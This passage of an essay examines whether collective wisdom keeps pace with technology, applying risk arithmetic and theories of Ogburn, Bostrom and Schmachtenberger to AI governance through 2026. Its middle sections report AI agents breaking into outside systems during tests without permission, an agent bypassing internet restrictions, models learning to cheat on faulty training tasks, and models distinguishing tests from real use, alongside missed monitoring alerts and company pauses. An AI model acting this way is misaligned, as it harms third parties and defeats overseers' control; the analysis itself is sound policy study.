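The trend in risk matters more than its starting level. A world that starts at 5% and steadily reduces the risk does as well over a century as one stuck at 1%, and far better after that. A world that starts out safer than both does worst, because its risk grows. Once the risk is falling, however, halving its starting level helps about as much as doubling its rate of decline, since *R* depends only on the ratio between them.

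Ord himself judges that the risk of existential catastrophe was about one in a hundred over the twentieth century and is about one in six over the next hundred years. Spread evenly, one in six is about 0.18% a year, much less than in the first row of the table. But if the risk stayed at that level, humanity would still have only a 16% chance of lasting a thousand years.

The arithmetic also implies that keeping pace may not be enough. Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to capability divided by wisdom. If both grow by 10% a year, the risk stays the same, and a constant risk eventually leads to catastrophe. For the risk to fall by 5% a year, wisdom would have to grow by nearly 16% a year (1.10/0.95 ≈ 1.158).

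A yearly rate describes some risks better than others. A false alarm at a missile base can happen in any year, so that risk accumulates with time. The risk from AI may instead come with each new, more capable system. If ten generations of AI each carried a 1% risk, the chance of getting through all ten would be about 90%, whether they took five years or fifty. Slowing down would then help only if people used the time to make each generation safer.

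In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk from building AI depends on what developers and governments choose to do, and rejects the comparison to a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. This is a fair objection to the first row of the table, but it doesn't show which of the other rows describes the world.

### Two rates without a common unit

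Researchers can measure how quickly some technologies improve, but nobody has a comparable figure for wisdom. Psychologists' wisdom questionnaires agree poorly with one another, and even if they agreed, their scores wouldn't show how fast wisdom grows. A rise in a group's average from 3.0 to 3.3 on a five-point scale doesn't mean the group has become 10% wiser, because the scale has no true zero.

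Measuring the lag in years avoids this difficulty, because both the appearance of a danger and the response to it have dates. Ogburn's half-century is one such measurement, and the response to leaded petrol took about as long. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the chemists' warning about the ozone layer. These three cases are too few and too famous to show that responses are getting faster, but a historian could collect a few hundred.

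Heather Osborne argues in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist* that Ogburn's hypothesis is scientifically and theoretically unsound. The faults she identifies include problems with measurement and causal explanation, biased selection of cases, and an assumption that culture ought to progress. Ogburn's text supports her point about selection. He accepted that a society with enough foresight might adapt before the technology changed, but he limited his analysis to cases where this had not happened, so it can show how long lags last but not how common they are.

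Rules sometimes come before the uses of technology they forbid. Governments agreed to ban nuclear weapons from orbit in 1967, before anyone had stationed one there. Many countries have banned the cloning of human beings, although nobody is known to have cloned one. A fair estimate of how far wisdom lags behind technology would have to count these cases too.

### How much wisdom is enough?

Danger may depend on whether wisdom reaches a certain threshold, rather than on how far it lags behind technology. A government laboratory might keep a deadly virus in a freezer. If it acquires a strain ten times as deadly, its staff don't have to become ten times as wise to leave the freezer shut. People who were reliable enough for the old strain may be reliable enough for the new one, although a mistake would now do more harm.

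The best reply is that technology also changes how many groups can make a deadly virus. Suppose each of these groups has a 0.1% chance of releasing it in any year. With ten groups, the chance that at least one releases it is about 1% a year. With 10,000 groups, a release is almost certain, even though no group has become less wise. Amodei has a similar worry about biological weapons. He thinks the people most motivated to kill on a large scale tend to lack the ability, and that future AI models could give it to them.

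A society's safety then depends on the least wise people with access to the technology, so its average wisdom is the wrong thing to measure. According to *Metacrisis*, Schmachtenberger has said that looking after godlike technologies requires the wisdom of Bodhisattvas, who in Buddhism put off their own liberation to help others. If the threshold is that high and applies to everybody with access, no large society will reach it. Restricting access would be more realistic than waiting for everyone to become that wise.

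### When technology makes people wiser

New instruments often reveal the harm that older inventions are doing, so technology and wisdom are less separate than the argument's premises assume. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, using a detector he had invented. His measurements helped to prompt the research behind the 1974 warning about the ozone layer. People have to know about a harm before they can restrain themselves to prevent it. A detector can provide that knowledge, but it can't make anyone care about skin cancer in another country, which collective wisdom also requires.

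Some knowledge about a technology may be impossible to get before it exists. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to show the behaviour that now worries researchers. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two would be valuable now, because researchers can learn a great deal from current models.

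If he is right, wisdom about AI can't get far ahead of AI, and there may be only a short time between learning about a danger and facing it. But this view benefits his company, because it implies that the company was right to keep building. The argument also covers only technical research. If AI development had slowed in 2023, governments could have used the time to train inspectors and draft laws, neither of which required a more advanced model.

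### When the gap closes by itself

Ogburn's own example counts against the premise that nothing closes the gap by default. Nearly all American states passed compensation laws within about a decade of the first. The laws gave employers a financial reason to prevent accidents. The frequency of accidents fell by about half between 1912 and 1917 in a group of iron and steel plants that made up about a quarter of the industry, although factors other than the laws probably contributed. American road deaths per mile driven have fallen by more than 90% since the early 1920s, while cars have become much more powerful.

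In these cases, harm produced pressure for reform, which is negative feedback. This feedback worked because the accidents were visible, frequent and small enough for society to survive. Society would not get a second attempt after an existential catastrophe, so the premise is much more plausible for the worst dangers than for ordinary ones. Competition can also stop people from acting on what they learn, as Schmachtenberger argues about AI companies.

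A smaller accident may give warning of a larger one, though nobody can rely on it coming first. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, was "fundamentally untenable". In September he called for slower progress, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes him as still calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but the attack does seem to have made him more cautious.

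### A century of alleged lags

Ogburn warned in 1922 that lags would pile up as technology changed faster, perhaps until a revolution removed many of them at once. Civilisation has survived the hundred years since, which may count against the argument if it was as convincing then as it is now. Ord answers, much as Schmachtenberger does about competition, that humanity had no means of destroying itself before 1945. The lag alone was therefore never enough to cause a catastrophe, so the argument needs separate evidence that a given technology could do damage on that scale.

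Optimists draw the opposite lesson from the same history. Amodei ends his January essay with the hope that humanity tends to find, "seemingly at the last minute, the strength and wisdom needed to prevail". But only survivors can look back on this record, which is also a weakness of the record on nuclear war.

Imagine 1,000 planets where the yearly risk of extinction is 4% and another 1,000 where it is 0.1%. After 81 years, about 37 of the high-risk planets and 922 of the low-risk ones still have inhabitants, who all look back on a record with no extinction. Philosophers still disagree about what the inhabitants can learn from that record. On one view, they learn nothing, because anyone who was there to look would have seen the same thing. On another view, they should ask which kind of planet they are likely to be on. Since 922 of the 959 inhabited planets are low-risk, the probability that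 theirs is low-risk is 96%.

The problem is less serious for disasters that leave survivors. A nuclear war would probably not kill everyone, so people could have observed one, and the fact that they haven't is real evidence. But as the 81-year calculation showed, that evidence can't rule out a risk of 1% a year. AI systems more capable than today's have no track record.

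## Have institutions kept pace with AI? The record to 2026

Governments and companies have been responding to AI for long enough that anyone can use the recorded dates to measure the lag in days, whereas Ogburn measured it in decades. Several of these dates come from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems without permission.

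How fast an institution responds doesn't determine how well it responds, so speed and quality need separate scores. The table covers speed. The four marks of collective wisdom are more helpful for judging quality: whether a group notices errors early, takes account of harm to outsiders, keeps commitments under pressure and prefers decisions it can reverse.

| Starting point | Response | Time between | Position in December 2026 |
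|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission proposes the AI Act, 21 April 2021 | Commission can enforce duties on general-purpose models, 2 August 2026 | 1,929 days | Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic but had opened no formal proceedings by 4 December |
| The same proposal | Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems, 2 December 2027 | 2,416 days | Sixteen months later than first planned |
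| Commission investigates X over sexual images made with Grok, January 2026 | EU ban on AI systems that make such images without consent, 2 December 2026 | About 11 months | In force |
| Illinois governor signs an audit law, 6 July 2026 | Law takes effect, 1 January 2027 | 179 days | Not yet in effect |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, 11 July 2026 | OpenAI discloses its role, 21 July 2026 | 10 days | State and EU inquiries under way |
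| Earliest Anthropic incident, April 2026 | Anthropic discloses three incidents, 30 July 2026 | At least 13 weeks | EU inquiry under way |
| OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July 2026 | United States announces AI dialogue with China, 25 September 2026 | 66 days | Next exchange was due by November |
| OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July 2026 | White House accord with six companies, 29 September 2026 | 70 days | Voluntary |

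Some rows cover the time from a danger to a response, while others cover the time from one legal step to the next, so ranking them against each other would be a mistake.

### Five years to a European law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. In August 2026 it gained the power to enforce the Act's duties on *general-purpose models*, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete, doubled about every 207 days. At that rate, it would have doubled a little over nine times between those two dates, a roughly 640-fold increase.

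This comparison is only suggestive, because it depends on the start and end dates chosen. The 2021 proposal had almost nothing to say about general-purpose models. Legislators wrote most of the rules for them after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and counting from that day to the start of enforcement gives 1,341 days, or six and a half doublings. According to the European Commission's guidance, companies' duties applied from 2 August 2025, a year before its enforcement powers did. From ChatGPT's release to that date is 976 days, or fewer than five doublings. The law's delay can therefore correspond to 640-fold growth or about 26-fold growth, depending on the dates used.

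The pacing problem mainly affects rules that describe a particular technology, so a law does not become half as useful each time the length of tasks AI can complete doubles. For example, the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but legislators let the European Commission change that number without a new law.

Much of the delay was also deliberate. According to the law firm CMS, the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, so 731 of the 1,929 days were a phase-in period for companies and regulators to prepare.

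The phase-in was too short for *high-risk systems*, such as AI that employers use to select staff or banks use to assess credit. The duties for stand-alone systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU moved the date to 2 December 2027. It gave high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as machinery, until 2 August 2028. CMS blames the delay on late technical standards and guidance, and on the slow creation of national authorities.

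The EU postponed these duties quickly, though postponing a duty is easier than designing one. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the Commission's proposal to 19 November 2025 and the amendment's entry into force to 27 July 2026, 250 days later and six days before the old deadline. The same amendment also tightened the law. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that in January the Commission opened an investigation into X over sexual images that people had made with its AI tool, Grok. The amendment banned AI systems that produce such images without consent. The ban took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The National Law Review's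 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause on regulation.

The EU therefore does well on reversibility and badly on keeping commitments. It gave up its own deadline because public bodies weren't ready, not because AI that rejects job applicants had become less dangerous.

### A law for products, an accident in testing

The Commission's new powers took effect 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure. It can now demand documents, access models, order companies to reduce a risk, and fine them €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

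The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, began by writing to companies in October to ask how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored them after release. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that companies had reported incidents but that she still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that she also said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. On 4 December, 136 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that formal proceedings might begin that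 month or in January.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October on a dispute over whether the Act covers the incidents. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models already on the market, and these models were still in testing. A Commission official answered that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out of the test and affects the EU market. Punto Informatico, which quotes the official in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, expects this broad reading to lead to legal battles.

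If the lawyers are right, the EU's main problem was that its legislators expected danger to come with a product, not that they were slow. A similar law passed in 2022 would have had the same gap. The pacing formula can't detect this kind of mistake because it measures only time.

Resources are another weakness. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the policy group Pour Demain found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Pour Demain and others object that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check.

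Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the state's new law as the third comprehensive state law on the most advanced AI and the first to require independent safety audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts it with the laws of California and New York, which mostly require companies to assess and disclose their own risks. The governor signed the law five days before the attack on Hugging Face. The law's effect will depend largely on how often auditors visit and what they can see. OpenAI first treated a model as having "High" cyber capability in February 2026 and named its first "Critical" one in September, so an auditor who came only in January would have missed both changes.

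### Slow to notice, quick to disclose

Companies can act faster than legislatures, and once OpenAI and Anthropic knew what had happened, both did. They took much longer to find out.

OpenAI's agents began to show the relevant behaviour in May, more than two months before the attack, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on the company's technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds two missed chances. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack began, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue.

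Hugging Face announced on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it, but it did not know whose they were. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face to ask whether OpenAI was also affected. OpenAI realised on 20 July that the agents were its own, at least seven weeks after the first sign, and told the public the next day.

The contrast was even greater at Anthropic, where the evidence had been in the company's files for up to three months before a two-day search found it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest incidents to April. The company began to look on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had identified all three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It notified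 the victims on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two victims it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything.

OpenAI's admission led a competitor to check its own work, and that search is the best example of collective learning in the record. Meta later reported that its models had also hacked real systems during testing. NASA's scheme for reporting near misses in aviation works on the same principle, but it gives pilots some protection from penalties in return, whereas OpenAI received a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general. That accountability is reasonable after a break-in, but it may make the next company slower to report one.

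Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why problems had been building up. AI companies train models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. If a task is faulty, the model may learn to cheat. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating practice tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped changing them for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. It had also concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, and moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work.

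This is wisdom lag on a small scale, except that the people in charge noticed it and slowed down before an accident forced them to. But the effort largely overlooked safety tests, especially those run by outside partners, where the three incidents had happened. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms, much as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June. At both companies, the detectors worked better than the people responding to their warnings, so more detectors would solve only part of the problem.

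### What the pauses cost

After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the tighter security brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it covers. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted this run on 28 August under new security rules and was still holding back some smaller runs on 1 September.

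Two weeks is a short time even in AI development. If time horizons double every 207 days, they grow by about 5% in 14 days (2^(14/207) ≈ 1.05). OpenAI probably gave up less than this, because its other research continued.

Anthropic paused its riskier practice tasks for several weeks, and most of the training had resumed by the end of August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered a general pause for its most capable models unnecessary as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Six months earlier, it had dropped its pledge to pause if safeguards fell short.

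OpenAI's handling of Astra, its next flagship model, is a better example of keeping a promise. The company's safety framework, which dates from 2023, requires stronger safeguards for a model that reaches the critical level in cybersecurity. On 6 August its staff concluded that they could not rule this out for Astra, and they published the finding the next day in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company then slowed Astra's development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading laboratory had previously slowed development of one of its own models over cyber risk. Customers began to get access on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement, so keeping the promise did not require a very large sacrifice.

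Despite the new safeguards, another agent got around OpenAI's internet restrictions during training on 20 September, and within five days the company announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead tied the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). If the Press Trust of India's account is right, OpenAI noticed the September failure in days, rather than the weeks it had needed in the summer, but it still wasn't good enough at preventing such failures.

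Nearly all these dates come from the companies. OpenAI asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the July attack, and they published 91 pages. But according to Fortune (2026), the company asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the warnings of May and June, which matter most for judging whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack.

### Promises between governments and companies

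The American government's fastest action of the year used powers it already had. In June, export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 offline for 18 days, until the company restored it with a filter against one technique for finding software flaws. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* notes that, as a side effect, a Chinese model led the rankings of accessible models in the meantime. Hugging Face used the same model to analyse the July attack, because two of Anthropic's models had refused to read the logs.

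New powers take longer to establish. By August, members of Congress were calling for measures such as an AI Kill Switch Act, described in an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. An agreement came before any law. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

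Seventy days is fast for a government, but the White House had already obtained similar promises in July 2023, when seven companies, including four of the six that signed in 2026, agreed to have outsiders test their models before release. An executive order that October required developers of the most powerful models to report their test results to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. By 2026, Washington was again relying on voluntary promises, though the models had become much more capable. This sequence fits Boyd's complaint that governments keep reversing one another's policies.

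On 25 September, after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called it simply an AI dialogue. The two governments had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and agreed that November that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The table counts from OpenAI's disclosure, but the two presidents might have reached the same agreement without it.

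An incident channel requires little of either side. Neither has to slow down or let anyone inspect its laboratories, and each benefits if the other doesn't mistake a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. In this respect it is more like the direct line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 than an arms treaty. The direct line came eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, so the 2026 governments compare well on speed.

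Uuk reports that in November the EU renewed its push for a global pact, hoping that Democratic victories in the American midterm elections would make agreement easier. Virkkunen is pursuing the idea through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, all of which usually move slowly.

### What experts knew and what they expected

At a summit in Britain in November 2023, several governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* to give them a shared account of the evidence on AI's dangers. The second edition came out in February 2026, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair and contributions from more than 100 experts. It warns of an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's, made harder because some models could tell a test from real use, so testing before release had become less reliable.

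The report is good evidence that institutions can learn together, but a yearly publication is hard to keep current when its subject changes monthly. OpenAI released its first model with "High" cyber capability in the same month as the second edition, and reached "Critical" before a third came out. Bengio's team had already started publishing shorter updates between editions in October 2025 to keep up with such changes.

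Forecasts could in principle give slow institutions an earlier start, but forecasters have so far tended to underestimate AI's progress on tests. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of prediction, expected it in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google reached the gold standard in July 2025. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), also from the institute, finds signs of the same error in newer forecasts, concluding from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

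Governments can't correct for this by doubling every forecast, because experts have also overestimated how much AI would help with real work. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial in which 16 programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI allowed on a random selection. Economists had predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine-learning experts had predicted 38%. Instead, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Those tools are now old and the result is weak evidence about current ones, but the forecasters were wrong about tools they could already use.

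A rule can avoid some of this uncertainty by depending on what a model can do rather than on the date. OpenAI's framework relies on testing models for the critical level, so nobody had to predict in 2023 when one would reach it. The EU's high-risk duties, by contrast, will begin on 2 December 2027 whatever AI can do by then. The weakness of OpenAI's approach is that the company itself decides when a model has reached the critical level.

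### When slowness helps

Institutions are arguably doing better than talk of lag suggests. Some responses took days, and the slow ones may not have been late, because businesses have been slow to adopt AI too. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) cites Census figures in which the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If it kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of all firms would be using AI in a little under five years, about as long as the EU took over its AI law. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of the largest companies were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%.

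Slow adoption is a good defence of the EU's decision to postpone the high-risk duties, since those duties cover the use of AI by employers, banks and police forces. But it does not protect against dangers that begin in the laboratory. For example, no customers were using the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Haste can also produce bad law. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024. Its governor signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it. The state repealed the law before it took effect and replaced it with a narrower one, due to begin in January 2027. The law firm Akerman attributes the repeal to political pressure and a lawsuit by xAI that the federal government joined. The original law may have been badly made, but the repeal is clearer evidence that it had powerful opponents.

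The AI Act is a stronger example. If the EU had passed the 2021 proposal within a year, the law would have had almost no rules for general-purpose models, months before ChatGPT made them the main subject of debate. The delay gave legislators time to add those rules. But they could also have amended a law already in force, and the 250-day postponement suggests that amendments can be quick. Passing a simple law early and correcting it often may be better than waiting, provided that legislators do make the corrections.

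### Lags that no table can include

These cases can't establish how well institutions deal with AI in general, because there are few of them and they became known through announcements. Undiscovered incidents appear in no list, and the lag before their discovery is still growing. The intervals for OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore likely to be shorter than the true average, especially since two of Anthropic's three victims had noticed nothing.

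Dates also can't show what would have happened otherwise. Nobody knows whether a fully staffed AI Office with clear authority over testing would have prevented the July attack, or whether OpenAI would have paused without the publicity.

Successful prevention is even harder to count. Anthropic suspects that its work on faulty practice tasks prevented more serious incidents. To test this, its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model attacked outside systems to a greater degree than Anthropic's released models did. The experiment makes the company's suspicion more plausible, but accidents that the April freeze may have prevented cannot be dated and listed in a table.

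## Slowing the technology or improving collective decisions

People who think technology is advancing faster than collective wisdom can try to slow the technology, improve how societies make decisions, or use AI to help make them. Daniel Schmachtenberger thinks all of these remedies must avoid giving anyone total control, because preventing a catastrophe that way would only replace it with another disaster.

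### Collapse or control

An *attractor* is a state that a system tends towards and returns to after a disturbance, like a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl. Schmachtenberger thinks civilisation is heading for one of two attractors. The Consilience Project's *In Search of the Third Attractor Part 1* (2022), which introduces an interview with him, describes them as chaotic breakdown and the oppressive systems of control that people build in response. His *third attractor* is a stable social order that avoids both.

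P2P Foundation's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis* explains that he finds the choice hard because the obvious cure for each failure leads to the other. Suppose a student with cheap equipment could make a deadly virus at home. A frightened government might read everyone's messages and search flats without a warrant. Those powers could stop the student, but the government could also use them to stop a strike or an opposition party. A country that forbids such powers protects its opposition, but it may never notice the student.

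The dilemma applies mainly to prevention by surveillance. Many other measures, such as better ventilation, vaccine factories and grain reserves, make a catastrophe less likely without giving the government information about anyone. In the terms of Arnscheidt and colleagues, they reduce vulnerability rather than the hazard, and reducing vulnerability usually takes less control.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

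The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more willing to accept surveillance. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), he compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody knows how to uninvent a technology.

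His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition has three features:

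- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No world authority can reliably solve coordination problems between states.
- People's motives vary so much that a few would help destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom's best-known example is "easy nukes". Building a nuclear weapon requires uranium or plutonium, which are hard to get. If anyone could have released the energy of the atom by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, cities would probably not have lasted long.

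He considers four remedies: restricting technology, changing people's motives, extremely effective policing, and effective global governance. He doubts that the first two could do enough alone. To illustrate the policing, he imagines everybody wearing a tag round the neck with cameras and microphones. Software would look for suspicious behaviour, and officers would respond. He calculates that if this cost $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world GDP.

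Accuracy would be a harder problem than cost. Suppose one person in a million, or 8,000 people worldwide, would release a home-made pandemic virus, and a single release would be catastrophic. To have a 99% chance of stopping them all, the system's chance of missing any one of them could be no more than about one in 800,000. If it also wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 on an average day, officers would have 800,000 false alarms to check daily, each time intruding on someone who had done nothing.

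Bostrom does not claim that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and he doesn't recommend handing out surveillance tags now. He warns that building a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use it that way. He and Schmachtenberger both fear catastrophe and totalitarian control, but Bostrom thinks there may be civilization-destroying technologies ("black balls") that only near-total surveillance could contain.

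The surveillance needed to control a dangerous technology depends largely on how many people could build it. If building it takes a data centre the size of a small town, inspectors can watch a few companies and leave everyone else alone. This is still true of the most advanced AI, but it may not remain true, because developers learn to get the same ability from less computing power, and anyone can copy a model once its developer has published it. Controlling AI early may therefore need far less surveillance than controlling it late.

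### What a third attractor would have to be

A free and careful society can be an attractor only if it is stable. Its members must not gain by leaving, and the people who enforce its rules must not be able to take over. It must defend itself against outsiders who reject those rules, and Schmachtenberger told Hagens that Tibet lost to China even though it was not a worse place to live. It must cope with inventions that its founders never considered. People must also be able to get there from today's society by steps that each make sense to those taking them.

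Small yearly risks of collapse and permanent tyranny both compound over time. In an invented example, a free but chaotic world might have a 1% yearly risk of collapse and a 0.1% yearly risk of permanent tyranny, while a closely watched world might have the reverse. Either world would have a 33% chance of avoiding both for a century. If both risks were 0.1%, the chance would be 82% over a century but only 14% over a thousand years. A third attractor would therefore have to keep reducing both risks rather than settle at a tolerable compromise.

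Nobody has shown that such an order exists. The Civilization Research Institute's *Reality Check* (2025) finds no historical precedent for any strategy that could prevent both catastrophe and "control dystopias". It argues that even the best-funded efforts to improve the world, including the environmental movement and arms control, failed to slow the harm and often added to it.

That verdict rests on a poor test, because the document mostly checks whether a harm kept growing, not whether it grew less than it would have otherwise. It describes the world's nuclear arsenal as thousands of times deadlier than at the start of the Cold War, when there were only a handful of bombs, but the number of warheads has dropped by more than 80% since the 1980s. Its list of the environmental movement's efforts includes campaigns against CFCs, which succeeded. The argument also weakens the document's case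 for a third attractor, because if every known method of changing the world backfires, a plan for one probably will too.

There are small precedents for escaping a multipolar trap without a tyrant. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described villages that had shared pastures, forests and water for centuries without exhausting them. In Törbel, in the Swiss Alps, a rule from 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the common pasture than they could feed through the winter. The villagers made and enforced the rule themselves. But they could count each other's cows, and overgrazing gave no village a military advantage over its rivals.

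In a forum discussion of a talk by Wilberg, Robert Bunge, a college teacher and sympathetic reader, objected that alignment needs a standard and asked whether any past civilisation had met it. He wanted working prototypes as well as visions. Wilberg agreed that "civilisation" was a doubtful term, changed it to "global system", and said he would like to model that system mathematically. Until someone does, "third attractor" only names a requirement, and the practical proposals have to be judged on their own merits.

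### Asking for brakes

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number soon passed 1,200. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stresses that the letter requests the means to slow development, not a slowdown now.

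*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AI above a specified level of capability is developed in a given jurisdiction. Delaying a release does not count as pacing, because the capability keeps growing inside the company.

Six weeks later Dario Amodei called for an actual slowdown in "We Must Pace the Frontier". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the whole internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

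- *Embedded evaluators.* Outsiders work inside each company with access like an employee's. They check its safety practices and report incidents, much as some bank supervisors sit among a bank's staff.
- *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
- *Global coordination.* Democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian states, as far as each side can verify them.

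Anthropic committed itself to the first step, and OpenAI promised to match it. If the evaluators can see what a company does, they give rivals a way to check on one another, which most failed agreements lacked. But Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given the evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect their trade secrets.

In a sequel on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes the speed limit as a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed training its next model by at least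 six weeks, from November to January.

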